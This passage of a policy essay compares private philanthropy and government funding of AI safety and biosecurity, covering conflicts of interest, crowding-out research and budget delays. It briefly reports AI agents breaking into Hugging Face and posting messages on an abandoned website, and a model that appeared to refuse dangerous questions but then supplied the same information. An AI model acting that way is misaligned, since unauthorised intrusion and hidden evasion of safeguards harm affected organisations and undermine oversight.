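No foundation could close the $11 billion annual gap in the American countermeasures budget, and none could have put 1,200 armed guards on the streets of Belgrade. States' legal powers matter at least as much as their money. A regulator can stop a sale and a court can order a company to hand over documents, while a private group needs permission for everything it does inside a company.

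In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The company let in investigators from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models, and from Redwood Research. According to Fortune (2026), they had six days at OpenAI's offices, could examine only the attack on Hugging Face, and had no access to the internal model that was largely responsible. In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator Blumenthal, citing the *New York Times*, told OpenAI that it had given them data from only one week. Other researchers later found nearly 20,000 messages on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. A public investigator with the power to demand records might have found the messages sooner.

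OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot program that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four participants: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI chose them and released the rules on conflicts of interest and on when the groups may publish.

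Blumenthal wants a law that makes independent audits mandatory. The law would need a state behind it, but the state wouldn't have to do the auditing. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress left the auditing of listed companies to private firms and in 2002 created a board, funded by compulsory fees, to inspect those firms. A similar law for AI could leave the testing to METR and Redwood and take away the AI companies' control over what the testers see. The need for legal force is therefore a strong argument for regulation but a weaker one against donor-funded experts.

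### Giving as a form of power

The political theorist Rob Reich argued in *Just Giving* (2018) that a foundation is an odd institution for a democracy to encourage. A company that serves its customers badly loses them, and a politician can lose an election, but a foundation has neither customers nor voters. It can also follow its founder's wishes forever, and taxpayers subsidize it.

The subsidy is large for the new AI fortunes. Suppose a founder has $1 million in listed shares that were once worth almost nothing. Selling them would incur federal capital gains tax of up to $238,000. Giving them to charity avoids that tax and, if the founder's income is large enough, saves up to $350,000 in income tax. The gift then costs the founder about $412,000 and the Treasury up to $588,000, although the founder alone decides where the money goes. (The Treasury's loss is smaller if the founder would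 never have sold.)

Emma Saunders-Hastings, another political theorist, argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that even gifts that do good can let donors take over decisions that citizens should make together, and that conditions on a gift can treat the recipients as unable to judge for themselves. NTI's offer to the IAEA raises this concern because it set both a price and a deadline for governments. But a condition is easier to defend when the recipient is in a position to refuse. The IAEA's board could refuse, and developing countries held out until supporters changed the text.

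Poorer or weaker bodies often can't. The Gates Foundation has in recent years supplied around a tenth of the World Health Organization's income, nearly all of it for purposes the foundation chose, above all polio. In 2008 the *New York Times* reported on a memo by Arata Kochi, who ran WHO's malaria program. He complained that the foundation's dominance of malaria research risked stifling diversity of views among scientists, because so many depended on the same money and had reason to defend one another's work.

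Kochi's complaint about concentrated funding applies well to AI safety. Coefficient Giving supplied about three quarters of what the main private funders gave in 2025, so a researcher who disagrees with its priorities has few other sources of funding. More diverse donors would help, and so would more public money. Gates had become so important to WHO partly because governments had paid so little, and in 2022 WHO's member states agreed to raise their compulsory dues until these cover half of its core budget.

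### Who paid Redwood and who chose it

Critics of private funding have their most specific evidence in AI, where some donors own shares in the companies that their grantees examine. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, OpenAI chose the investigators, but they said they took no payment from it, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Donations fund METR, and Stan reported that Redwood was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

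Coefficient's founders have moved their stake in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, into a nonprofit, but other links remain. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. So if the donors' interests influenced Redwood at all, they would have made it too harsh on OpenAI. The same links would be more worrying in an investigation of Anthropic, where they would encourage leniency.

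The investigators also depended on OpenAI's models. They used an estimated $400,000 in credits for them and warned that this could weaken the investigation, according to Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*. METR accepts model access and tokens from several AI companies and says it discloses any conflict it can't remove. Some of the investigators have since warned that technical changes in a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, could make such investigations harder, according to Blumenthal's letter, which suggests they weren't protecting OpenAI. The limits OpenAI set on time, data and scope probably did more damage to the investigation than anyone's funding.

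Jaan Tallinn has a more direct conflict of interest, if the Substack essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* is right. It identifies him as the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies on safety, and as the lead investor in Anthropic's $124 million round in 2021. He also attends Anthropic's board meetings as an observer, and an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI. SaferAI has issued three downgrades, so it doesn't simply rate companies favorably, but the essay found no published conflict-of-interest policy. An early investor in a drug company who also funded the institute rating its drugs would normally have to disclose the link.

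International bodies can have conflicts of interest too. The UN acknowledged conflicts on its AI panel after Byline Times reported on the panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*.

### The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio

In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave $17.2 million to SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. The money is for an early warning system that reads the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs, so it can detect a new germ without knowing in advance what to look for. A separate division of SecureBio tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological dangers.

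The foundation's wealth is its stake in the company, and the two have nearly identical boards. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the foundation was real or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". SecureBio announced that the grant would not influence what it says about models from OpenAI or any other firm, and that the foundation agreed. The two divisions have separate leaders and budgets.

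One good piece of evidence that the separation works is an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that SecureBio's AI team published in April 2026, while the application was pending. It found that on several tests the model seemed to refuse a dangerous question but then gave a closely related answer that supplied the same information. A group trying to please its funder would be unlikely to release that finding then. But one report can't rule out that the group's assessments will gradually become more generous over the years, especially if the warning system comes to depend on a renewal.

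Critics of the grant also objected that it gives OpenAI political cover, since the company can point to the foundation's work on pandemics while its models get better at biology. SecureBio can't prevent that, though it can keep criticizing the company. Critics also objected that OpenAI pays SecureBio to test its models, as is common in the field. This is the more serious conflict of interest, because the money goes to the same team that writes the assessment. A multiyear grant not tied to any particular test would leave that team freer than a fee for each model does.

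### What the hostile tallies count

In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, attacked what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He claimed that rich effective altruists had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). The figure came from the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations and traced much of their money to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest.

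A billion dollars is a believable total for all private AI safety grants up to then, but it is wrong to call all of it propaganda, because it includes technical work in university laboratories and other efforts to study or reduce the risk. Sacks also pointed out that 83 percent of people polled in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States, though that gap has many possible causes. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the donors' main concerns.

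The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, published much larger numbers. According to the *New York Post*, the group said a network centered on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion, publicly pledged another $37.8 billion, and given $611 million to candidates, "dark money groups" and AI safety organisations. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the account deceptive. The $5.9 billion is far too high for AI safety alone. Private grants for 2025 and donors' plans for 2026 come to only about $2 billion, and all the earlier years added much less. Coefficient also funds global health and animal welfare, so the total probably includes money for things like malaria nets.

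The $611 million mixes election spending with research grants. AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on the 2026 races, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi 2026). That would be 8 percent of the $611 million if the two counts covered the same years. Some of the donors gave to both parties. The industry also spends heavily. Its main political fund, Leading the Future, still had more than $31 million in the middle of the year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million to the fund.

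Weiss-Blatt's underlying complaint is fairer than the totals. She calls the movement top-down, and a handful of donors do provide most of its money. That should make even people who agree with those donors about AI uneasy, since the next large donor could as easily fund the other side. Sacks's objection to interested money also applies to Sacks himself, who is a venture capitalist.

### Foundations as long-term experimenters

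In *Just Giving*, Reich argues for keeping foundations because their lack of accountability can be useful. Companies need a profit and elected officials need results before the next election, so neither is well placed to pay for a risky idea that may not be proven for twenty years. A foundation can try the idea and, if it works, offer it to voters and their representatives, who decide whether to adopt it.

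AI safety before 2023 fits this description closely. Donors paid for research that no government wanted, and governments later set up institutes that took up some of the same questions. The Nunn-Lugar Act fits it too, since Congress could have rejected what the Harvard researchers proposed. A donor gains much less power by paying for a study that officials may ignore than by paying half the cost of a public agency.

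But the defense of philanthropy as experiment gets weaker as a field matures, because an experiment is supposed to end. Donors now expect to spend around ten times as much on AI safety as governments do, and some of their grantees do routine testing of commercial models. That's closer to running a public service than to trying out an idea. If Reich is right, donors should be working to hand the testing over to a body that answers to voters, but the handover depends on whether that body can be trusted with it.

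### Public bodies that lose their independence

In the spring of 2026 CAISI's director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, left after four days, reportedly pushed out (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

In June, administration officials told the center to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while they carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed *Wall Street Journal* sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. President Trump's order of 2 June told the Treasury and two security agencies to set up classified tests of how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with developers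 and researchers, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Budd's office.

Secrecy makes sense for some of CAISI's work, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks would help attackers, but it's harder to justify for all of it. Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the center publish again where possible, and cited its public findings on security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. The Associated Press reported that the center had still not resumed publishing as of November. The AP's account of staff reporting informally to the White House came from two former officials.

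Some people the AP describes think closer ties to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Others fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry. The AP's sources were anonymous, and nobody has shown that the White House changed a result, but outsiders can't check this when a center doesn't publish its findings.

Other American science has had similar trouble. *Documenting the Trump administration assault on public health research* (Salmon, 2026) describes a study of 244 scholarly and news sources on political interference. The study found that the government had disrupted almost 6,000 NIH grants worth nearly $15 billion, many of which it later restored after challenges, and that researchers had begun to change their behavior for fear of sanctions. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the administration has also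 dismissed hundreds of outside experts who advised federal agencies.

Britain's AISI still publishes, but it too has ties to the companies. In February 2026 OpenAI promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund AISI created for research on keeping AI systems under control (Business Today, 2026). AISI also tests OpenAI's models. OpenAI's pledge is small beside AISI's budget, and a separate charity administers the grant, but critics would object if a donor-funded group had the same arrangement.

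These cases weaken the claim that moving the work to governments would free it from outside interests, but governments are still more accountable than donors, whom voters can't remove. Budd and Blumenthal can question officials in public, Congress could include a publication requirement when it writes CAISI into law, and voters can replace an administration that hides test results. But elections take years, and in the meantime outside groups such as METR can publish findings that a federal office may have to keep to itself. They can do so only while the companies give them access, which is a better reason to require audits by law than to end private funding.

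## Does government money drive out private giving or attract it?

If Congress gave CAISI the budget its supporters want, private donors might decide that model testing no longer needed their money and spend it elsewhere. Or they might take the new funding as a sign that the subject was serious and give more. Economists have argued about this since the early 1980s. Most of their evidence comes from ordinary charities such as food banks and shelters, and their findings depend heavily on the method they use.

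### A grant that changes nothing

Peter Warr and Russell Roberts argued in the early 1980s that a tax-funded grant might not increase a charity's total funding, because donors would cut their gifts by the same amount. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian generalized the result in 1986. The result surprised economists, as Andreoni and Kanbur recall in *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (2007), but it is now standard in graduate courses.

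Suppose two donors have $150 each and support the same research institute. Each wants to make x × G as large as possible, where x is the money the donor keeps and G is the institute's total income. A donor who takes the other's gift as fixed does best by giving until x equals G. If each gives $50, each keeps $100 and the institute has $100, so neither would gain by giving more or less.

Now the government taxes each donor $20 and gives the institute the $40. If the donors still gave $50 each, the institute would have $140 and each donor would keep only $80, so both cut their gifts to $30. Each donor then keeps $100 and the institute has $100 again, because gifts fell by the amount of the grant. Taxing one donor the full $40 has the same effect, because that donor cuts the gift to $10 and the other still gives $50.

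*Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) shows that government money adds to the total only once it has driven gifts to zero. In this example, a tax of $60 on each donor would end all gifts, and the institute would have $120.

The result depends on strict assumptions. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, stress that the tax must fall only on people who give, and must not stop any of them from giving. If the $40 came from a third person who gives nothing, the two donors would cut their gifts to about $37 each and the institute would have $113, so its total would rise by a third of the grant. This case is closer to real life, since most of the taxpayers who fund AISI have never given to AI research. Donors must also know about the grant and see a public dollar as a perfect substitute for their own. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* adds that the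 result fails if donors take into account how their gifts affect prices.

### Warm glow and signals of quality

James Andreoni's best-known objection is that people also enjoy giving, a motive he called "warm glow". If each donor in the example instead maximizes x × G × g, where g is the donor's own gift, each gives $90 at first and about $76 after the same tax and grant. Total gifts fall by about $29, so the institute gains about $11.

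A government grant can also attract private gifts, because donors may take it as a sign that a public agency has reviewed the charity and found it worth funding. Heutel (2012), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, found in the tax returns of American nonprofits that public grants attracted private gifts, and that the effect was stronger for younger charities, which donors know less about.

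Some projects also need a large sum before they can start, and no donor wants to be the only one who pays. According to NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, fundraisers often collect about 30 percent of the target from a few large donors before they announce a campaign. A government grant can also provide this early money.

### Evidence from ordinary charities

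Simply comparing charities' government grants with their private gifts is misleading, because an event such as a hurricane increases both. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, tried to isolate the effect of the grants using the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002. Each extra $1,000 in grants reduced private gifts by $727, and reduced fundraising explained the whole drop. The charities spent $137 less on fundraising, which lowered gifts by $772. If they had kept up their fundraising, gifts would have risen by $45.

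Andreoni and Payne then studied more than 13,000 Canadian charities, whose returns separate gifts by individuals from money given by foundations and other charities. *Crowding Oot* (2013) reports that private income fell by 83 to 98 percent of the value of the grants, again mostly because the charities cut their fundraising. When a charity received a grant, individuals gave more to it directly. Foundations and other charities gave less, which accounted for about a third of the total loss. Andreoni and Payne's explanation is that a foundation already knows how good a charity is, so it learns from the grant only that its own money now matters less.

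A British study by Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith found no such loss. It covered more than 5,000 applications for National Lottery grants between 2002 and 2005. A panel of citizens scored the applications and then met to choose the winners, sometimes picking a charity over one with a slightly better score. Winners' total income rose compared with that of similar losers, and the rise lasted beyond the year of the grant. Charities with incomes below £1 million benefited most.

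Laboratory experiments find much more crowding out than studies of real giving. *Government support and charitable donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017) combined the published estimates. In experiments, an extra dollar of government support reduced gifts by 64 cents on average, while in other data it increased them by 6 cents.

A typical experiment gives one person $18 and a partner $2, and lets the first pass on any amount. Other pairs start with $15 and $5, as if a tax had already moved $3. Pure altruists who would have given at least $3 in the first version should give $3 less in the second. According to IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, people reduced their giving by less than $3. Crowding out was complete when experimenters told people that a tax on their own money paid for a charity's support, but small when they left the source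 unclear. Most donors outside a laboratory have only a vague idea of what the government gives their favorite charity.

Donors may also switch to other causes. De Wit, Neumayr and colleagues (2026), in *Does Public Funding Discourage or Shift Private Philanthropic Donation?*, found no link across 19 countries between public spending and the amount people gave. But where governments spent more on health and social protection, more people gave to the environment, international aid and culture.

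### Fields with a handful of funders

These numbers don't carry over easily to nuclear security, biosecurity or AI safety, where a few foundations supply most of the private money and their staff read government budgets. In *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking suggest that laboratory experiments find more crowding out partly because they have few donors and make the tax obvious. Foundations in these three fields are closer to those conditions than someone who gives $50 to a food bank is.

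Funders who look for neglected problems resemble the theory's pure altruists even more closely. By their formula, an additional dollar does less good as public spending grows, so they should move some of their money elsewhere. But a foundation that moves money out of a field has to spend it on something else, so crowding out in one field may mean more money for another.

In the American data, government money reduces private giving mainly because charities cut back on fundraising. This works differently in these fields. A research group with four funders doesn't raise money through mailing campaigns. It might write fewer grant applications after winning a government contract, but its funders know it well and could call to ask why.

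Small fields also depend on extreme gifts, which statisticians prefer to leave out. Andreoni and Payne removed four charities that had received such gifts in a single year, and report that excluding cases like these changed their main results dramatically. In AI safety, a grant like the $160 million for Resolution is a large part of the year's total giving.

### Nuclear security and biodefense

The laboratory estimate that each government dollar displaces 64 cents of private giving cannot hold in nuclear security. NNSA's nonproliferation account grew from about $2.0 billion in 2018 to $2.3 billion in 2021. At the estimated rate, that growth should have displaced well over $150 million in private gifts, but donors gave only $84 million in 2018. Private giving did fall by two thirds over those years, but for reasons that seem to have little to do with NNSA. MacArthur left because it saw no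 way to reach its goal, not because it thought governments had already reached it.

The number of foundations in the field had been falling since at least 1984, and it more than halved between 1988 and 1994, while Congress was starting the Nunn-Lugar program. That timing makes this earlier decline look more like crowding out, but the end of the Cold War probably explains both the later departures and the new program.

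In biodefense, private funders arrived as public money grew. The Sloan Foundation, then the main private funder of work on bioterrorism, started its program in 2000 and continued it for about a decade, while federal spending rose several times over. NTI began its biological work in the same period. Sloan closed its program after federal spending had leveled off, so a sudden increase can't have caused the closure, though some of its staff may have felt that the government was now handling the subject adequately.

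Crowding out could also have happened without leaving a record. A foundation that considered biosecurity in 2003, saw billions of federal dollars and chose malaria instead would not appear in any list of funders that left the field. Open Philanthropy entered the field in the 2010s despite the size of the federal budget, because it thought little of that money went to preparing for the worst pandemics.

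### AI safety since 2023

Private giving to AI safety has grown greatly since governments opened the first AI safety institutes in 2023, and private funders have started new ventures alongside them. In late 2023, around the time Britain opened its institute, AI companies and donors including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. The fund later gave over $5 million to 11 projects chosen from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

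That doesn't prove the institutes attracted the money, because rapid progress in AI gave governments and donors the same reason to spend more, as the hurricane did in the charity studies. AI progress also made some of the donors much richer.

The totals also can't rule out that government money drives out private giving. By the narrow count, governments are spending at most $125 million on AI safety in 2026, compared with the $1.5 billion expected from donors. Even if every public dollar had displaced a private one, donors would have given at most 8 percent more without the government spending. Nobody could detect an effect that small while giving was nearly tripling in a year.

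In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge gave $500,000 to the research group FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research to test whether AI models manipulate people. Both groups were working for the EU AI Office, which had a legal duty to police such risks but lacked enough capacity to test for them. The law made these private grants more useful because the test results could now lead to enforcement. But the European Commission could have paid for the tests itself, and it may never budget for them if donors keep paying.

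Economists disagree about how often private gifts displace public money. Heutel found no effect of gifts on government grants, but de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking cite two studies of American higher education in which private giving reduced public subsidies.

Founders Pledge has also spent money to protect a public budget. It gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and press work in defense of Britain's AI safety institutions, because it thought political support for them had weakened. Within months the Treasury announced another £120 million for AISI. The grant may have helped a little, but the break-ins by AI agents that summer would have been a strong argument for the funding even without it.

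### Programs with shared budgets

In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a program of up to $20 million that it ran with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF's founding law lets it accept gifts if the donor's only restriction is that they serve NSF's general purposes. The donors gained the use of NSF's reviewers and its reach into universities, and NSF gained money for a subject that Congress had not funded separately. We don't know how much NSF would have spent on the subject without the donors.

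AISI's Alignment Project began in July 2025 with about £15 million. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By February 2026, when OpenAI joined, it had grown to about £27 million. AISI's researchers help judge the proposals, which gives funders without their own experts the quality signal described in the theory. That signal matters less to Schmidt Sciences, which already had an AI safety program and may have moved money from there to the project.

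The AI Biosecurity Lab has the largest headline total of the three, but much less of it is cash. The Cabinet Office listed these contributions.

| Contributor | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million | Public funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing and model credits, access to models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, access to models, technical support |
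| Google DeepMind | No sum given | Joint research, possibly access to models |
| Basecamp Research | No sum given | AI biology models and expertise |
| Philanthropic donors | None announced | The government intends them to contribute |

The lab can't use credits for the companies' models to pay virologists. But if it would have spent £20 million of its own money on those models, the credits free that £20 million for staff and equipment. The other £180 million in credits is worth only as much as the extra computing is worth to the lab, which could be a great deal for designing vaccines and very little for collecting samples. According to *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026), a separate £65 million will pay for disease surveillance and countermeasures, so the lab may be able to leave some of that work to others.

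Stan noted that the announcement named no director, site or start date, and that Nvidia had made a similar pledge that month of $250 million in computing for British AI safety research. Public money, or at least a public project, seems to attract this kind of help. But the companies also benefit, because the lab's scientists will learn to work with their models, and OpenAI will provide access through a biodefense program it was already running. It will be clearer whether the lab also attracts gifts when a foundation with no product to promote decides whether to contribute.

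### Data that would settle it

The lottery study has the best design to copy. NSF and AISI presumably have scores for both funded and rejected applicants. A researcher could compare the private income of groups just above and just below the cutoff over five years.

A study comparing grant winners with near misses would have a small sample, though. Suppose there were 60 of each, the average grant was £500,000, and changes in private income had a standard deviation of £1 million across applicants. The study would then have a four in five chance of detecting a true difference of about £510,000. If grants displaced gifts at the 64 percent rate found in the laboratory, the difference would be £320,000, and the study would have less than an even chance of detecting it. Pooling several programs would help by enlarging the sample.

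Foundations could also publish their reasons for turning down proposals. A recorded refusal on the grounds that the government already funds the work is almost the only direct evidence that public money kept a donor away.

Britain had committed £360 million to its institute by May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), far more than the United States has given its center. But the same few donors fund groups in both countries, so differences in their grants may reflect where the good researchers live rather than the effect of government spending.

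A large increase in CAISI's budget would be a better test. Researchers could record now how much private funders give to groups that test AI models and to work that CAISI will not do, such as advocacy. If Congress then raised the budget from $11 million to $100 million, and gifts to the testing groups grew more slowly than gifts for advocacy, that would be decent evidence of crowding out.

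## Is private money faster, and when does speed matter?

If Congress did give CAISI $100 million, the money would arrive long after the first proposal. Supporters of private funding often point out that a donor can decide in days while a legislature takes years, which is roughly true of the ordinary American budget. The gap is much smaller when governments respond to an emergency, and many foundations are slow too.

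### One agency, three budgets

CAISI's parent agency, NIST, works on three years' budgets at once. When Gates and Szakal presented its budget on 16 June 2026, the administration was still reviewing NIST's plan for spending its 2026 appropriation, Congress was drafting the 2027 spending bills, and work on the 2028 request had begun.

Each year, NIST sends a budget request to the Commerce Department more than a year before the fiscal year starts. The department adjusts it and passes it to the White House budget office, usually in September. The president's budget for the whole government is due in early February. In 2026 it was late, and COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 LHHS Appropriations Bills* (2026) expected it only in the spring. House and Senate committees then amend their separate bills in sessions called markups and negotiate a common text, which both chambers must pass and the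 president must sign. The fiscal year begins on 1 October whether or not they have finished. Once the bill is signed, NIST writes a plan dividing the money among its programs, and the administration reviews it.

If a CAISI scientist had discovered a new danger on the day of that presentation and needed $5 million to study it, the wait for money through the next budget request would have been more than 15 months. The 2027 request had already gone to Congress, and 2028 money cannot arrive before October 2027. The wait would be 19 months if Congress were as late as it was with NIST's 2026 appropriation, and about two years if the review of the spending plan also took as long as in 2026. A legislator could add money to the 2027 bill sooner, or the center could rearrange the $11 million it has, but it would have to drop nearly half its other work to free $5 million.

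### Stopgaps and shutdowns

Congress has passed all its regular spending bills on time for only four fiscal years since 1977, most recently 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Gaps* (2026). In other years it has usually relied on stopgap laws called continuing resolutions. These let agencies continue existing work but bar most new projects, or "new starts", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Grants to States and Local Governments Under Continuing Resolutions*. About half of the 74 Pentagon acquisition programs that GAO surveyed reported that these laws affected their schedules, for example by delaying contracts.

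The current stopgap expires on 11 December 2026. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Appropriations Committee, has heard colleagues discuss only another stopgap, lasting until February or March. It might contain "anomalies", which are exceptions for particular programs. Without an anomaly for CAISI, its proposed increase for 2027 could arrive as much as halfway through the year it was meant for.

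When Congress fails to pass even a stopgap funding bill, agencies without money have to shut down most of their work. That happened three times in fiscal 2026. The first funding lapse began on 1 October 2025, lasted 42 days and affected the whole government. The second, in early 2026, lasted three days and affected the health department, but not NNSA or NIST, which already had full-year funding. The third lasted 75 days and affected only the Department of Homeland Security.

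In October 2025 NNSA sent 1,400 federal employees home and kept 400 working without pay, the first furlough in its 25-year history, according to Nuclear Newswire's *NNSA furloughs 1,400 employees, pays contractors until end of month* (2025). Its contractors, who run the weapons laboratories and plants, had money only until the end of the month.

The CDC planned to keep about 36 percent of its staff during a lapse in funding, according to HHS's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention*. They would still respond to urgent outbreaks, but the agency would stop analyzing routine reports on infectious diseases, which are one way to notice an outbreak before it becomes urgent. The administration also used the shutdown to send dismissal notices to more than 1,300 CDC employees. About 600 of the dismissals stood until a federal judge halted them, according to Michigan Public (2025).

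*Emergency Modifications to NIH Peer Review* (Reed, 2025) reported that the NIH had cancelled more than 370 peer review meetings covering over 24,000 grant applications. To catch up, reviewers at most meetings were to discuss only the top third of applications. Scientists with foundation grants could continue working, although many of them also depend on federal money.

### The first months of COVID-19

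The pandemic allows a direct comparison, because public and private funders faced the same emergency at the same time.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome |
| 23 January | CEPI announces its first three vaccine programs |
| 25 January | US health department commits $105 million from a reserve |
| 24 February | White House asks Congress for emergency money |
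| 6 March | President signs a $7.8 billion law |
| 11 March | CDC announces $605 million for state and local health departments |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| Early April | Fast Grants opens |
| 15 May | US government announces Operation Warp Speed |
| 14 December | First Americans receive an authorized vaccine |

CEPI, the pooled vaccine fund, moved first, announcing programs with the drug companies Inovio and Moderna and with the University of Queensland (CEPI 2020). It hoped to get from a genome to a human trial in 16 weeks. It could start quickly because it was already paying Inovio and Queensland for other vaccine work. The sums were small, with Inovio (2020) reporting a grant of up to $9 million.

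Only Moderna's vaccine succeeded. It reached its first volunteer in about nine weeks, but CEPI had paid only to make the trial doses. A federal research institute had helped design the vaccine and ran the trial.

The US government was only two days behind CEPI. On 25 January the health secretary drew $105 million from a CDC reserve for outbreaks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Coronavirus Preparedness and Response Supplemental Appropriations Act, 2020 (P.L. 116-123)*. Before the emergency, both funders had money in hand and someone with the authority to release it. Most of CEPI's money had come from governments, so its speed is weak evidence of how quickly private donors act.

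New public money took longer, but Congress wasn't the main cause of the delay. A month passed between the use of the reserve and the White House's request for new money. Congress then took 11 days to pass a law worth about three times the $2.5 billion the administration had expected to need. Five days later the CDC announced its first large awards, mostly by giving each health department 90 percent of its previous year's preparedness grant. This was fast because the formula required almost no judgment about quality.

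Operation Warp Speed shows that a government can act quickly on a large scale. By the end of 2020 the US government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). Companies started large-scale manufacturing before their trials had finished, in some cases at the government's financial risk. Officials also used the Defense Production Act to put vaccine makers' orders ahead of other customers' on 18 supply contracts, which no donor could have done. The program missed its target of 300 million doses, and the two companies with authorized vaccines had released only 63.7 million by the end of January 2021. Still, the first vaccinations came seven months after the program was announced.

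### Fast Grants

Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen started Fast Grants after finding that leading virologists were still waiting to learn whether they could redirect their existing grants to COVID-19. Scientists could fill in the form in under half an hour. The first awards went out within 48 hours and later ones within two weeks, according to the founders' account, *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (a16z, 2021). An ordinary NIH application takes 200 to 600 days.

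The founders raised more than $50 million and made over 260 grants, averaging about $190,000 each. Their donors included Jack Dorsey, Elon Musk and the Zuckerberg family's philanthropic fund, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research*.

Congress had given the NIH $836 million for the new virus before Fast Grants opened. But in May 2020 the University of California, Berkeley, reported that the NIH had not yet approved any of the many proposals from the university's researchers. The delay that Fast Grants got around was therefore mostly inside the NIH.

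In a survey of recipients, 64 percent said their work would not have happened without the grant, and 32 percent said it had happened a few months sooner. Recipients had reason to overstate the grants' effect because their own funder ran the survey. It also left out rejected applicants, whose experience could have shown how easily good projects found money elsewhere. The founders allow that most recipients might have found the money eventually, and their best guess is that the program brought some important work forward by about six months. They don't think it changed when vaccines arrived.

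Fast Grants' clearest successes were a saliva test from Yale and funding for laboratories that tracked new variants, which helped increase American sequencing about sixfold around the start of 2021. It also funded several drug trials, but very few took place, typically because university ethics boards and other administrators were slow to approve them.

The Seattle Flu Study, an earlier project funded by Bill Gates's private office, had been collecting nasal swabs before the pandemic. In late February 2020 its scientists tested some of them for the coronavirus without official permission and found a teenager who had caught it locally. The case was one of the first signs that the virus was spreading in the United States. Regulators soon told the scientists to stop because their laboratory was not certified to test patients.

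### Rapid grants for AI safety

Several AI safety funders offer quick decisions. On Manifund, an online platform, people with their own grant budgets can approve a project in days. Manifund made 234 grants worth about $6 million in 2025, an average of roughly $26,000. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has raised about $30 million over three years for urgent gaps. BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to the field, plans about $4 million in small grants for 2026. The new Lightcone Commons expects to give $20 million and aims to finish each round about two months after its deadline.

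If the tactical fund spends $10 million a year, these programs together will give about $40 million in 2026, under 3 percent of what private donors expect to spend on AI safety. Most of the rest moves more slowly. Applicants commonly report waiting three to six months for an answer, though that is less than half as long as the NIH takes. Open calls can also attract far more requests than they can fund. In 2023, Lightspeed Grants had $5 million to give and received about 600 applications asking for roughly $150 million.

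Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, the forerunner of AISI, moved as fast as most of these funders. The investor Ian Hogarth took charge in June 2023, two months after the government announced it, and by November it had hired researchers and become a permanent institute. A British government with a majority rarely has to bargain with legislators over £100 million. The taskforce also worked with existing outside groups, including the donor-funded team now called METR, so earlier private grants helped it start quickly.

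### The FTX Future Fund

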